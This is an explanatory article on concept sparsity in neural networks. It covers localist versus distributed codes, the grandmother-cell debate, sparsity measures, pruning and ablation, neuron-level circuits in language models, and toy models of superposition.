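# Concept Sparsity in Neural Networks and the Limits of Pruning

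## What do "unit", "concept", "sparse code" and "pruning" mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected elements. It gets its abilities from a very large collection of numbers, which are set by training on examples. Nobody decides where among those numbers the network stores what it has learned about dogs or quotation marks. A concept may be stored in one element, in a few, or in a pattern over thousands, and concept sparsity is how few elements represent each concept. Pruning means deleting parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or cheaper to run.

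If each concept sits in only a few places in a network, then most of the network should be dispensable for any one task, and what remains after pruning should show how the network does the task. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "sparse" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

### Units, weights and activations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave a description of these networks that still serves. Each element, or unit, carries a number, its activation. Units influence one another through connections, and every connection has a strength, or weight. The influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i multiplied by the weight from i to j. Typically, unit j adds up all the influences that reach it and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

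aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. ReLU units are often off, meaning they output exactly zero, so it makes sense to count how many are on.

Units usually come in layers. The input layer receives numbers that encode a picture or a piece of text, the output layer produces the answer, and the hidden layers lie in between. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. Smolensky compared weights to a conventional computer's program because they hold the system's knowledge.

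A concept, or feature, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quotation" or "dog's ear". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists names that other fields use for roughly the same thing, including "sources", "factors of variation" and "latent variables".

### Eight objects, three codes

Suppose a layer has to tell apart four animals and four vehicles, and each unit can only be on (1) or off (0). The three codes below can do this.

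| Object | Localist (eight units) | Sparse distributed (five units) | Dense distributed (three units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10000000 | 11000 | 000 |
| cat | 01000000 | 10100 | 001 |
| horse | 00100000 | 10010 | 010 |
| cow | 00010000 | 10001 | 011 |
| car | 00001000 | 01100 | 100 |
| bus | 00000100 | 01010 | 101 |
| bicycle | 00000010 | 01001 | 110 |
| train | 00000001 | 00110 | 111 |

A localist code represents each concept with one unit. A sparse distributed code represents each concept with a small subset of units, and these subsets may overlap. A dense distributed code represents each concept with a pattern over most or all of the layer.

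The codes differ most obviously in capacity. With N on/off units, a localist code can represent N objects and a dense code can represent 2ᴺ. A code that always switches on k of the N units falls between them. Switching on two units out of five gives ten patterns, two of which the table leaves unused. Two out of five is hardly sparse. A much sparser code, with ten units on out of a thousand, has about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns, compared with a thousand for a localist code of the same size. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) calls sparse codes "a favourable compromise" partly for this reason.

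If we delete the first unit of each layer, the localist code loses only the dog. In the dense code, every object becomes indistinguishable from another: the dog from the car, the cat from the bus, the horse from the bicycle and the cow from the train. The sparse code does best, since all eight of its patterns still differ from one another. However, the four animals now have only one active unit each, and the next layer's weights would have to be adjusted to decode them properly.

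Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* rates the fault tolerance of dense codes as "very high", but the toy dense code has no redundancy. Its three units have exactly eight possible patterns and it uses all of them, so every unit matters. A dense code in a large layer uses a tiny share of its possible patterns and can keep them far apart.

The codes also differ in how they represent two objects at once. A localist layer switches on two units, one for each object. In the five-unit code, a dog and a train together switch on the first four units, and so do a cat and a bus, so the two pairs can't be told apart. In the dense code, the units for the cat and the horse together form the pattern for the cow. Larger sparse codes have less of this problem because two small subsets of a big layer seldom overlap much. Földiák therefore says that sparse codes can represent "several" items at once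 and dense codes one.

But overlap also has benefits, such as helping a network generalise. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. If many of those units are also active for gorillas, the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, the gorilla's weights would stay the same, and the network would need an extra mechanism to generalise.

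Whether a code is localist depends on which concepts are in question. The first unit of the five-unit code is on for all four animals and for no vehicle, so it is a localist code for "animal" as well as part of a distributed code for dogs. Plaut and McClelland made this point in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with a model of reading that has one unit for each letter in each position. Its letter layer is localist for letters and distributed for words.

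The second unit of the same code is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things that have little in common, in this case the dog, the car, the bus and the bicycle. Plaut and McClelland treat the relatedness of the things a unit responds to as a separate dimension from sparsity, and note that a sparse code can still have units that respond to unrelated things. The code also represents eight objects with five units, which is a small case of superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

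### Grandmother cells and their critics

The argument over these codes began in neuroscience. According to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that the brain has single neurons, which he called gnostic neurons, for complex things such as faces, hands and emotional expressions. Jerry Lettvin, who didn't know of Konorski's proposal, introduced the popular name "grandmother cell" in a course at MIT around 1969. He told his students a story about a neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, and destroys them in the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who is plagued by his mother. After he recovers, Portnoy still understands "mother" in general but can't conceive of his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

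The story was a joke, but researchers now use the surgeon's method on artificial networks, removing something to see what is missing. Real neurons are less selective than the ones in Lettvin's story. Gross and his colleagues found cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that fire for faces or for hands, but Gross reports that even the most selective face cells usually also fire, more weakly, for a variety of other faces.

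In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, argued for distributed codes, partly on practical grounds. To represent a new concept, a localist network needs a spare unit with the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that if each of a million units connects at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any unit connects to all six units in a particular set is only one in a million. A distributed network only has to adjust its weights until a new pattern becomes stable. Smolensky proposed that the concepts people consciously use correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that single units have no such meaning.

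The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reopened the question in 2009, arguing that recordings of highly selective neurons fit localist models. In his view, a neuron may respond to several things and still code for only one, much as the unit for "blue" in a localist reading model becomes partly active when the model is shown "blur". In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers also complains that critics ignore the plausible version of the theory, which concerns only familiar items. *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells* (2019) likewise objects that the main evidence against such cells comes from tests with unfamiliar stimuli.

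Plaut and McClelland answered Bowers in 2010. They wrote that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on every possible thing, so an experimenter can only estimate how sparse its response is. They cited an estimate that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. That is about two million neurons per item, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different items, so the code is sparse but far from localist. Their deeper objection was about what counts as "one thing". People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen, so a localist theory needs units for classes of objects. But there are endless kinds of toast, and wherever the theorist stops adding units, some distinction that matters in some context will go unrepresented.

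Their reply also separates the question of which units become active for an item from the question of where the network stores its knowledge of that item. This distinction matters beyond brains. In the reading model, seeing "time" activates several letter units and a word unit. Only the word unit's connections hold the knowledge that those letters make a word, so removing that one unit means the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. Recording which units were active would not have shown which one was critical.

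### Four things that can be sparse

*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) uses "sparsity" to mean that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time. *Sparsity through evolutionary pruning prevents neuronal networks from overfitting* (Gerum, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2020) uses the same word for missing connections, and notes that even a network with every possible connection can have a sparse code. We need to distinguish between four quantities: the number of units per concept, the number of active units per input, the number of nonzero weights, and the number of parts that one task needs.

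None of these guarantees the others. When a street scene contains all eight objects, every unit in the localist layer is active, even though each concept still has only one unit. Conversely, a layer with a separate unit for each of a thousand animal species may have only one active unit per picture, while the concept "animal" is spread across all thousand units. A network with no zero weights may need only a few of them for a particular task, and a network with very few weights may need them all.

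In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao also links weight sparsity to circuit sparsity. If most weights are zero, then most units do not connect to most other units, so the connections between concepts are sparse too, if we treat the units themselves as the concepts.

For activations, a standard measure is the Treves–Rolls formula. With N units and activations r₁ to r_N, none of them negative, it is

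a = (Σ rᵢ / N)² / (Σ rᵢ² / N)

The value runs from 1/N, when a single unit is active, to 1, when all are equally active, so a low value means a sparse code. For on/off units, it is the fraction that are on, which is 1/8 for the localist code above and 2/5 for the five-unit code. The measure is more useful for graded activations. Five units at 10, 1, 1, 0 and 0 score about 0.28, although three of the five are on, because one unit dominates. Some researchers rescale the formula so that 1 means a localist code and 0 a dense one, as *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* does, so readers have to check which scale a paper uses.

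The same formula can measure sparseness across all units for one input (population sparseness) or across all inputs for one unit (lifetime sparseness). Földiák and Endres warn that selective units are not enough for a sparse code. If all the units in a layer fire together on one input in a hundred, each unit is highly selective, but the layer's code for that input is fully dense.

The L0 count, a cruder measure used for weights, is the number of weights that are not zero. A layer that translates the localist code in the table into the three-unit code has 8 × 3 = 24 weights and needs only 12 of them to be nonzero, one for each 1 in the right-hand column. Its L0 count is therefore 12 and its weight sparsity is 50%. "70% sparsity" means that 70% of the weights are zero. The count ignores size, so a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as a weight of 5.

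Activations can hide a sparse code. A concept may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and then no single unit looks selective. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

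where x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is how strongly the SAE uses direction i, and λ sets the price of using many directions at once. The sparsity that results belongs to the SAE's own activations. The layer under study may be as dense as before.

### Pruning, ablation and circuits

Pruning permanently removes weights or units by setting them to zero or deleting them. Removing a unit also removes all its incoming and outgoing weights. Engineers often then train the remaining weights further, which is called recovery training. This matters for interpretation because the retrained network may do the task in a new way.

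Ablation is a reversible test in which the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs. A third option is to use the unit's value on some other input. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on most sentences and 6 on questions. Setting it to 0 gives the next layer a value that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to its average, a little above 5, removes only the information about whether the sentence is a question.

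A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is claimed to carry out one task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Suppose the full network gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, guessing gets 50%, and the circuit alone gets 86%. The circuit recovers 36 of the full network's 40 points above chance, or 90%. This doesn't by itself show that the circuit takes the same steps as the full network.

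A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. Gross notes that there might be many grandmother cells for one grandmother, so losing one or two would do no harm. If a network has two identical dog units, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful but incomplete. One way to test for completeness is to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the network still recognises dogs, the circuit is missing something.

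### What "without loss" can mean

Pruning a network "without loss" can mean at least three things, some stricter than others. The strictest is that the pruned network gives the same output as the original on every possible input. This happens when a deleted unit was always off, or when two units have the same incoming weights and the engineer merges them by adding their outgoing weights.

Equal average accuracy on a test set is a weaker claim. A network that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly both before and after pruning may have changed 20 answers, by fixing its ten old mistakes and making ten new ones.

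The loosest claim allows a tolerance, such as a drop of one percentage point in accuracy. If one test question in two hundred is about chess, a network can fail every chess question after pruning and still stay within that tolerance. Language models are often evaluated by "loss" in a technical sense, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A small rise in that average may come from slightly worse predictions on all text or much worse predictions on one subject.

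## How many units carry one concept in a trained network?

A researcher can count the units that carry a concept by recording which units become active when the concept is present, or by removing units until the network can no longer use the concept. The two counts may differ. In Plaut and McClelland's reading model, several units are active for "time", but removing just one of them is enough to make the model lose the word.

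### Matching units to labelled concepts

Many of the best-known recordings come from image classifiers, whose layers are mostly convolutional. A convolutional unit is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. If the unit responds to lamps, its activations are highest where the lamps are.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to label units automatically. They put together a collection of pictures in which people had marked where objects, parts, materials, textures and colours appear, with 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they chose a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked every area where the unit was above it. They then compared these areas with the areas of each concept:

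IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that value is above 0.04.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels and lamps also cover 10,000. If the two areas share 800 pixels, the IoU is 800/19,200, or just over 0.04, and the unit counts as a lamp detector although 92% of the pixels it marks show something else. Each unit also gets only one label, so a unit that responds to both lamps and horses counts as a detector only for the one with the higher IoU.

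The method did help test earlier reports that single units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues applied it to a version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, that recognises scenes. They used a rotation to replace the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can reverse it, so the network's answers need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had aligned some concepts with individual units, even though the network could have worked equally well without that alignment.

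The number of detectors in a network is a poor guide to how well it works. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced its number of detectors. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Researchers have since used the same counting method to compare pruned and unpruned networks.

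A concept can also have more than one detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a larger classifier that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", matched two or more units. The network's training labels covered scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", but not airplanes. Still, one airplane unit could distinguish airliners and warplanes from other objects in a different set of pictures with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

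### Are these units really detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that hidden units are not object detectors. In their view, a detector should respond to most examples of its object and to little else. They sampled about 5,200 hidden units in AlexNet and recorded the units' activations on 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly.

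An earlier test counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. One AlexNet unit passes, since 59 of its top 60 images show Monarch butterflies. However, the data contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 95% of them, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more butterflies, but Gale and colleagues found that at the best trade-off between hits and false alarms, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

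They chose this trade-off by maximising a quantity called informedness:

informedness = (share of Monarchs above the threshold) + (share of other images below it) − 1

The butterfly unit scores 0.82. Its balanced accuracy, the measure that Bau and colleagues used for their airplane unit, is the average of the same two shares. It is 91%, higher than the airplane unit's. The butterfly unit looks excellent on one measure and very poor on another because Monarchs are rare. Fewer than one image in 500 shows one, so if a unit responds to a tenth of the other images, false alarms outnumber butterflies by about 58 to 1. Such a unit would be a poor butterfly detector if the next layer relied on it alone, but that layer combines many units, and weak evidence from each can add up.

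A strictly localist unit is activated more by every image of one category than by any image of another. No unit in the sample met this standard. For the best unit, only 8% of the images in its category activated it more than every image from other categories did. Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks, and none passed the 75% test. Strictly localist units exist in some small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) that learned to recall lists of words.

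### Reading a concept from a few neurons

One unit may be too few to represent a concept reliably, while two or three are enough. Researchers can test this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. They tested over 100 concepts on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

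For some concepts, one neuron was nearly enough. Some neurons in the middle layers were active almost only in French text, in Go code, or in patent documents. In the early layers, many neurons could distinguish "social security" from phrases that contain only one of the two words, but each was also active for many different unrelated phrases. The summed activation of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the data, because a phrase that strongly activates one of the three by coincidence seldom activates the other two. The three neurons form a sparse distributed code of polysemantic units, much like the five-unit code for animals and vehicles.

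Probes can overcount the neurons that carry a concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. A model may have one neuron for people who are alive, one for women and one for soccer. A probe for the combination would need all three, even though each carries a separate concept. Probes can also undercount. If ten neurons carry the same information, a one-neuron probe finds only one of them.

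Rare concepts are a problem here, as they were with the butterflies. One neuron seemed to be an excellent detector for the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines hits and false alarms. But in raw text, less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare to show up in a random sample of non-titles.

Larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, but the effect varied by concept. Factual concepts, such as a person's occupation, often had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while the results for parts of speech hardly changed with size. Some concepts may become less sparse as models grow. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts.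 The large model then has more neurons for capital letters, although each is more specific.

### What people can recognise

All these studies start from concepts that researchers have chosen and labelled. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether people can see what a unit responds to. The 481 online participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine that don't, and two new images, then chose which new image belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

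Other participants did the same task with directions instead of units. To find a direction to compare with each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the unit most. They then approximated the whole layer's activations on those images by

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a matrix of activations, A, as the product ZD, where neither Z nor D contains negative numbers. Each row of A holds the activations for one image, D contains ten directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. The method does much the same job as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Of the ten directions, only the one that was most often the strongest was kept.

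In the first experiment, on a classifier called ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time with directions and 78.8% with units. But if one panel showed vehicles and the other showed monkeys, people could choose by subject without noticing any visual pattern. When Colin and colleagues gave both panels similar subjects, the gap widened, with scores of 85.1% for directions and 76.2% for units. For VGG16, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. So people can often make sense of single units, but learned directions are easier to understand, especially in the deeper layers.

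This comparison also gives an idea of how much the count depends on the basis, meaning the set of elements that a researcher uses to describe a layer. Colin and colleagues measured how close each direction is to a single unit. For a direction d in a layer of p units, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in d and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for an equal mixture of all units. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units and none on the others would score 0.40. One visual pattern can therefore count as one learned direction or as something like 100 units. Real directions have unequal weights, though, and some of those units may contribute so little that the network wouldn't miss them.

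A different basis can make the same data much easier to interpret without making it more useful for prediction. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A sparse, non-negative version predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as a standard dense one. But the sparse version scored 92% on a test of whether people could interpret the individual dimensions, compared with 46% for the dense version.

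### Selective units are not always important

In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one highly selective French neuron to zero. The model's loss on French text rose by 8%, while its loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating a similarly selective French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. Removing a selective neuron may have little effect because its outgoing connections are weak or because other neurons perform the same function.

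Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selectivity predicts importance in image classifiers. They used an index of class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ₁, with its average on all other classes, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 9 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then ablated units and measured the drop in accuracy. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that ablating most single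 neurons had little effect on accuracy.

However, a network can lose the ability to recognize a whole class with little change in its overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduces accuracy on some classes.

Bau and colleagues made the same point with larger groups of units in their 2020 study of VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

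| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network keeps 88% of its advantage over guessing when using just the 20 units, compared with 11% when using just the other 492. The results for the other scenes were similar on average. Choosing 20 units for every scene gives 7,300 places to fill from a layer of 512 units, so the average unit must be in the top 20 for about 14 scenes. The layer's code for scenes is therefore sparse, but its units are heavily shared among scenes. The layer may represent a ski resort through units for the things found there, rather than through a dedicated "ski resort" unit.

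This also suggests why class selectivity was a poor guide. A snow unit may be very selective for snow, but snow appears in many kinds of scene, so the unit's class selectivity is low. Bau and colleagues found that units that best match a labelled concept tend to be important for many classes.

Redundancy makes single ablations hard to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues. When they removed one unit at a time, they got the same result as Morcos, but when they removed more and more units together, they found signs that selectivity is useful. Leavitt and Morcos also note that ablation can show only what a trained network relies on, not whether it needed to develop selective units during training.

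*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a test of whether networks need class selectivity. Researchers added a term to the training loss that penalises class selectivity, so the network had to learn its task while keeping its units unselective. They found that networks don't need class selectivity, and that in some cases learning it makes them worse. In a follow-up study, networks with less class selectivity coped better with corrupted images. A network can apparently learn the same task with very different units, so we can't infer how many selective units a task requires by counting them in one trained network.

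### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, uses for a simple grammar task. The model has to continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with the subject, which is harder when another noun comes between them.

| Start of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
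|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |

Each sentence has a counterpart in which the relevant noun changes between singular and plural, so the right and wrong verbs swap. The score m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next word before it turns these numbers into probabilities. Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs per template to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

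Each of the model's 32 layers contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word separately. The MLP block first computes the activations of more than 14,000 neurons. A weight matrix then mixes these activations into a shorter list of numbers, the block's output. Earlier studies that compared neurons with SAEs usually treated these output numbers as the "neurons".

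The number of units depends heavily on whether they are counted before or after the MLP's output weights mix them. If only one neuron is active and its outgoing weights are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, one nonzero activation becomes four nonzero numbers in the output. Arora and colleagues also point out that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons, while nothing comparable singles out individual numbers in the output. In their tests, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

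**Choosing the neurons.** Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take very long, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from its gradient, which is how fast the score changes with the neuron's activation. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between a sentence and its twin. This can be wrong because the gradient may itself change between the two activations. If the score is a² and the activation a rises from 0 to 2, the score rises by 4, but multiplying the gradient at the end (4) by the change in a (2) gives 8. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. In this example the average is 2, which gives the correct answer, 2 × 2 = 4. The method can be noisy in deep models, and Arora and colleagues needed ten passes through the model to compute it.

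They got better results with RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP freezes parts of the model, such as the attention pattern, at their values for the given sentence. The rest of the model is then almost entirely linear, so the gradient no longer changes along the way. The exception is where the model multiplies two quantities, g and u. Each would get credit for the whole product, for a total of 2gu instead of gu, so RelP halves the gradient there. They used RelP only to rank the neurons and tested the resulting circuit in the original model.

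To test the circuit, Arora and colleagues kept its top-ranked neurons and mean-ablated the rest. They measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's score that the circuit recovers, after subtracting the score with every neuron ablated from both. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit and calculated the same share for the remaining neurons. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the full model scores 5, the model with every neuron ablated scores 1, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2, the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

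With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE directions. With RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 of the model's roughly 450,000 MLP neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The true number may be smaller, because a neuron that matters at two words is counted twice. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues ranked them without using the twin sentences. In two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs, and about as small as circuits of SAE directions.

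The connections were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons to get above 80% faithfulness, so a circuit with few units can still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Are neurons the wrong basis after all?

Many researchers turned to SAEs because they believed neurons don't give sparse circuits. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that this belief came partly from comparing SAEs with the wrong set of numbers and ranking those numbers with a noisy method. If neurons and SAE directions give equally small circuits, neurons have the advantage that they are exactly what the model computes and can be found without training a second network. An SAE only approximates a layer, so a circuit made of its directions also has to account for an error term with no clear meaning.

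This doesn't contradict Colin and colleagues' finding that directions are easier for people to recognise. They studied image classifiers and measured whether people could see a pattern, not how many units the network needs. A neuron can be essential for a task and still be hard to describe. For example, one neuron that Arora and colleagues found for the sentences about secretaries activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Both patterns relate to plurals, but the neuron doesn't cleanly represent "plural".

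A circuit of 200 neurons also doesn't show that 200 neurons carry one concept, because the circuit combines several steps. To choose the right verb, the model has to detect whether a noun is plural, identify the subject and select a verb form. In the sentences about secretaries, middle-layer neurons mostly register whether the first noun is singular or plural, and neurons in the last few layers prepare the verb. The circuit also leaves out some things that the model needs. The count excludes the attention blocks, and mean ablation preserves whatever all the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so neurons that supply this information can seem unnecessary.

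Arora and colleagues also choose the neurons separately for each task. The same neurons may contribute to many other tasks, as the units for ski resorts do, and we can infer little from the number for one task about how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. The sentences are also very simple, with only two verb forms to choose between. More varied behaviour might need many more neurons, and a set of neurons can pass ablation tests without being the set the model normally uses.

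Another of their experiments comes closer to counting neurons per concept. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B should get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including two for Texas and four for "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

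This is good evidence that a few neurons can control a single step of reasoning, but weaker evidence that only a few neurons carry the concept, since the other 234 neurons also met the threshold for importance. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they are active on every input. The four neurons for "say a capital" are the ones whose descriptions mention capitals, and some of the rest may contribute to the same step in ways that are harder to describe.

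## Why do some concepts get their own units while others share them?

A language model may have a neuron that is active almost only in French text, while the neurons that represent "social security" each respond to many unrelated phrases. To find out why, researchers have mostly trained networks small enough that they can work out the best possible encoding by hand. In these networks, whether a concept gets its own unit depends partly on chance and partly on how often concepts occur together, how much each one matters for the task, which nonlinear function the units use and what the training penalises.

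### Rare concepts can share

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then recover it. Each number xᵢ stands for one concept. It is zero when the concept is absent, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the narrow layer, and column i of W is the direction that represents concept i. To read the concept back, the network measures how far h points in that direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance.

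*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the simplest case, in which a network has one hidden unit for two concepts. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could dedicate the unit to the first concept and always treat the second as absent, which is wrong on a fraction p of inputs. Or it could set the unit to +1 for the first concept and −1 for the second, and use one ReLU to read the positive values and another to read the negative ones. Sharing the unit this way fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel out and the network misses both. If each missed concept counts as one mistake and p is 5%, a dedicated unit averages five mistakes per hundred inputs and a shared unit averages 0.5. Sharing produces fewer mistakes whenever p is below one half.

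The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout of the same unit explains only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. Elhage and colleagues saw the same difference in networks with 20 concepts and five hidden dimensions. Linear networks always kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. Networks with a ReLU readout did the same when concepts were common, but they stored more concepts in overlapping directions as concepts became rarer, beginning with the less important ones.

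### Five concepts in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five equally important concepts, two hidden dimensions and a 5% chance of each concept being present, the network arranged the concepts' directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. If the concepts are labelled A to E around the pentagon and only A is present, with a value of 1, the hidden activity also has a component of 0.31 along the directions for B and E.

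| Concept | Angle from A | Reading without a bias | Reading with a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0.69 |
| B and E | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| C and D | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D, and the bias removes the false readings for B and E. The bias also lowers A's reading, but the network can correct this by making all the directions about 20% longer and scaling the bias to match. So the network can recover any single concept perfectly, even with five concepts in two dimensions. The trained networks do something similar, with a slight negative bias and longer directions.

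The chance that at least one of A's two neighbours is present is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If A is absent and only one neighbour is present, the bias removes the interference. If A is present too, its reading is too high. The error is worse when two concepts that aren't neighbours are present together. A and C, for example, produce a vector that points towards B, so the network outputs B instead of A and C.

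However, two or more of the five concepts are present on only 2.3% of inputs. If the network gave its two dimensions to two of the concepts, it would miss at least one of the other three on 14% of inputs. The pentagon would be a poor choice if each concept were present half the time, since two or more would be present on 81% of inputs.

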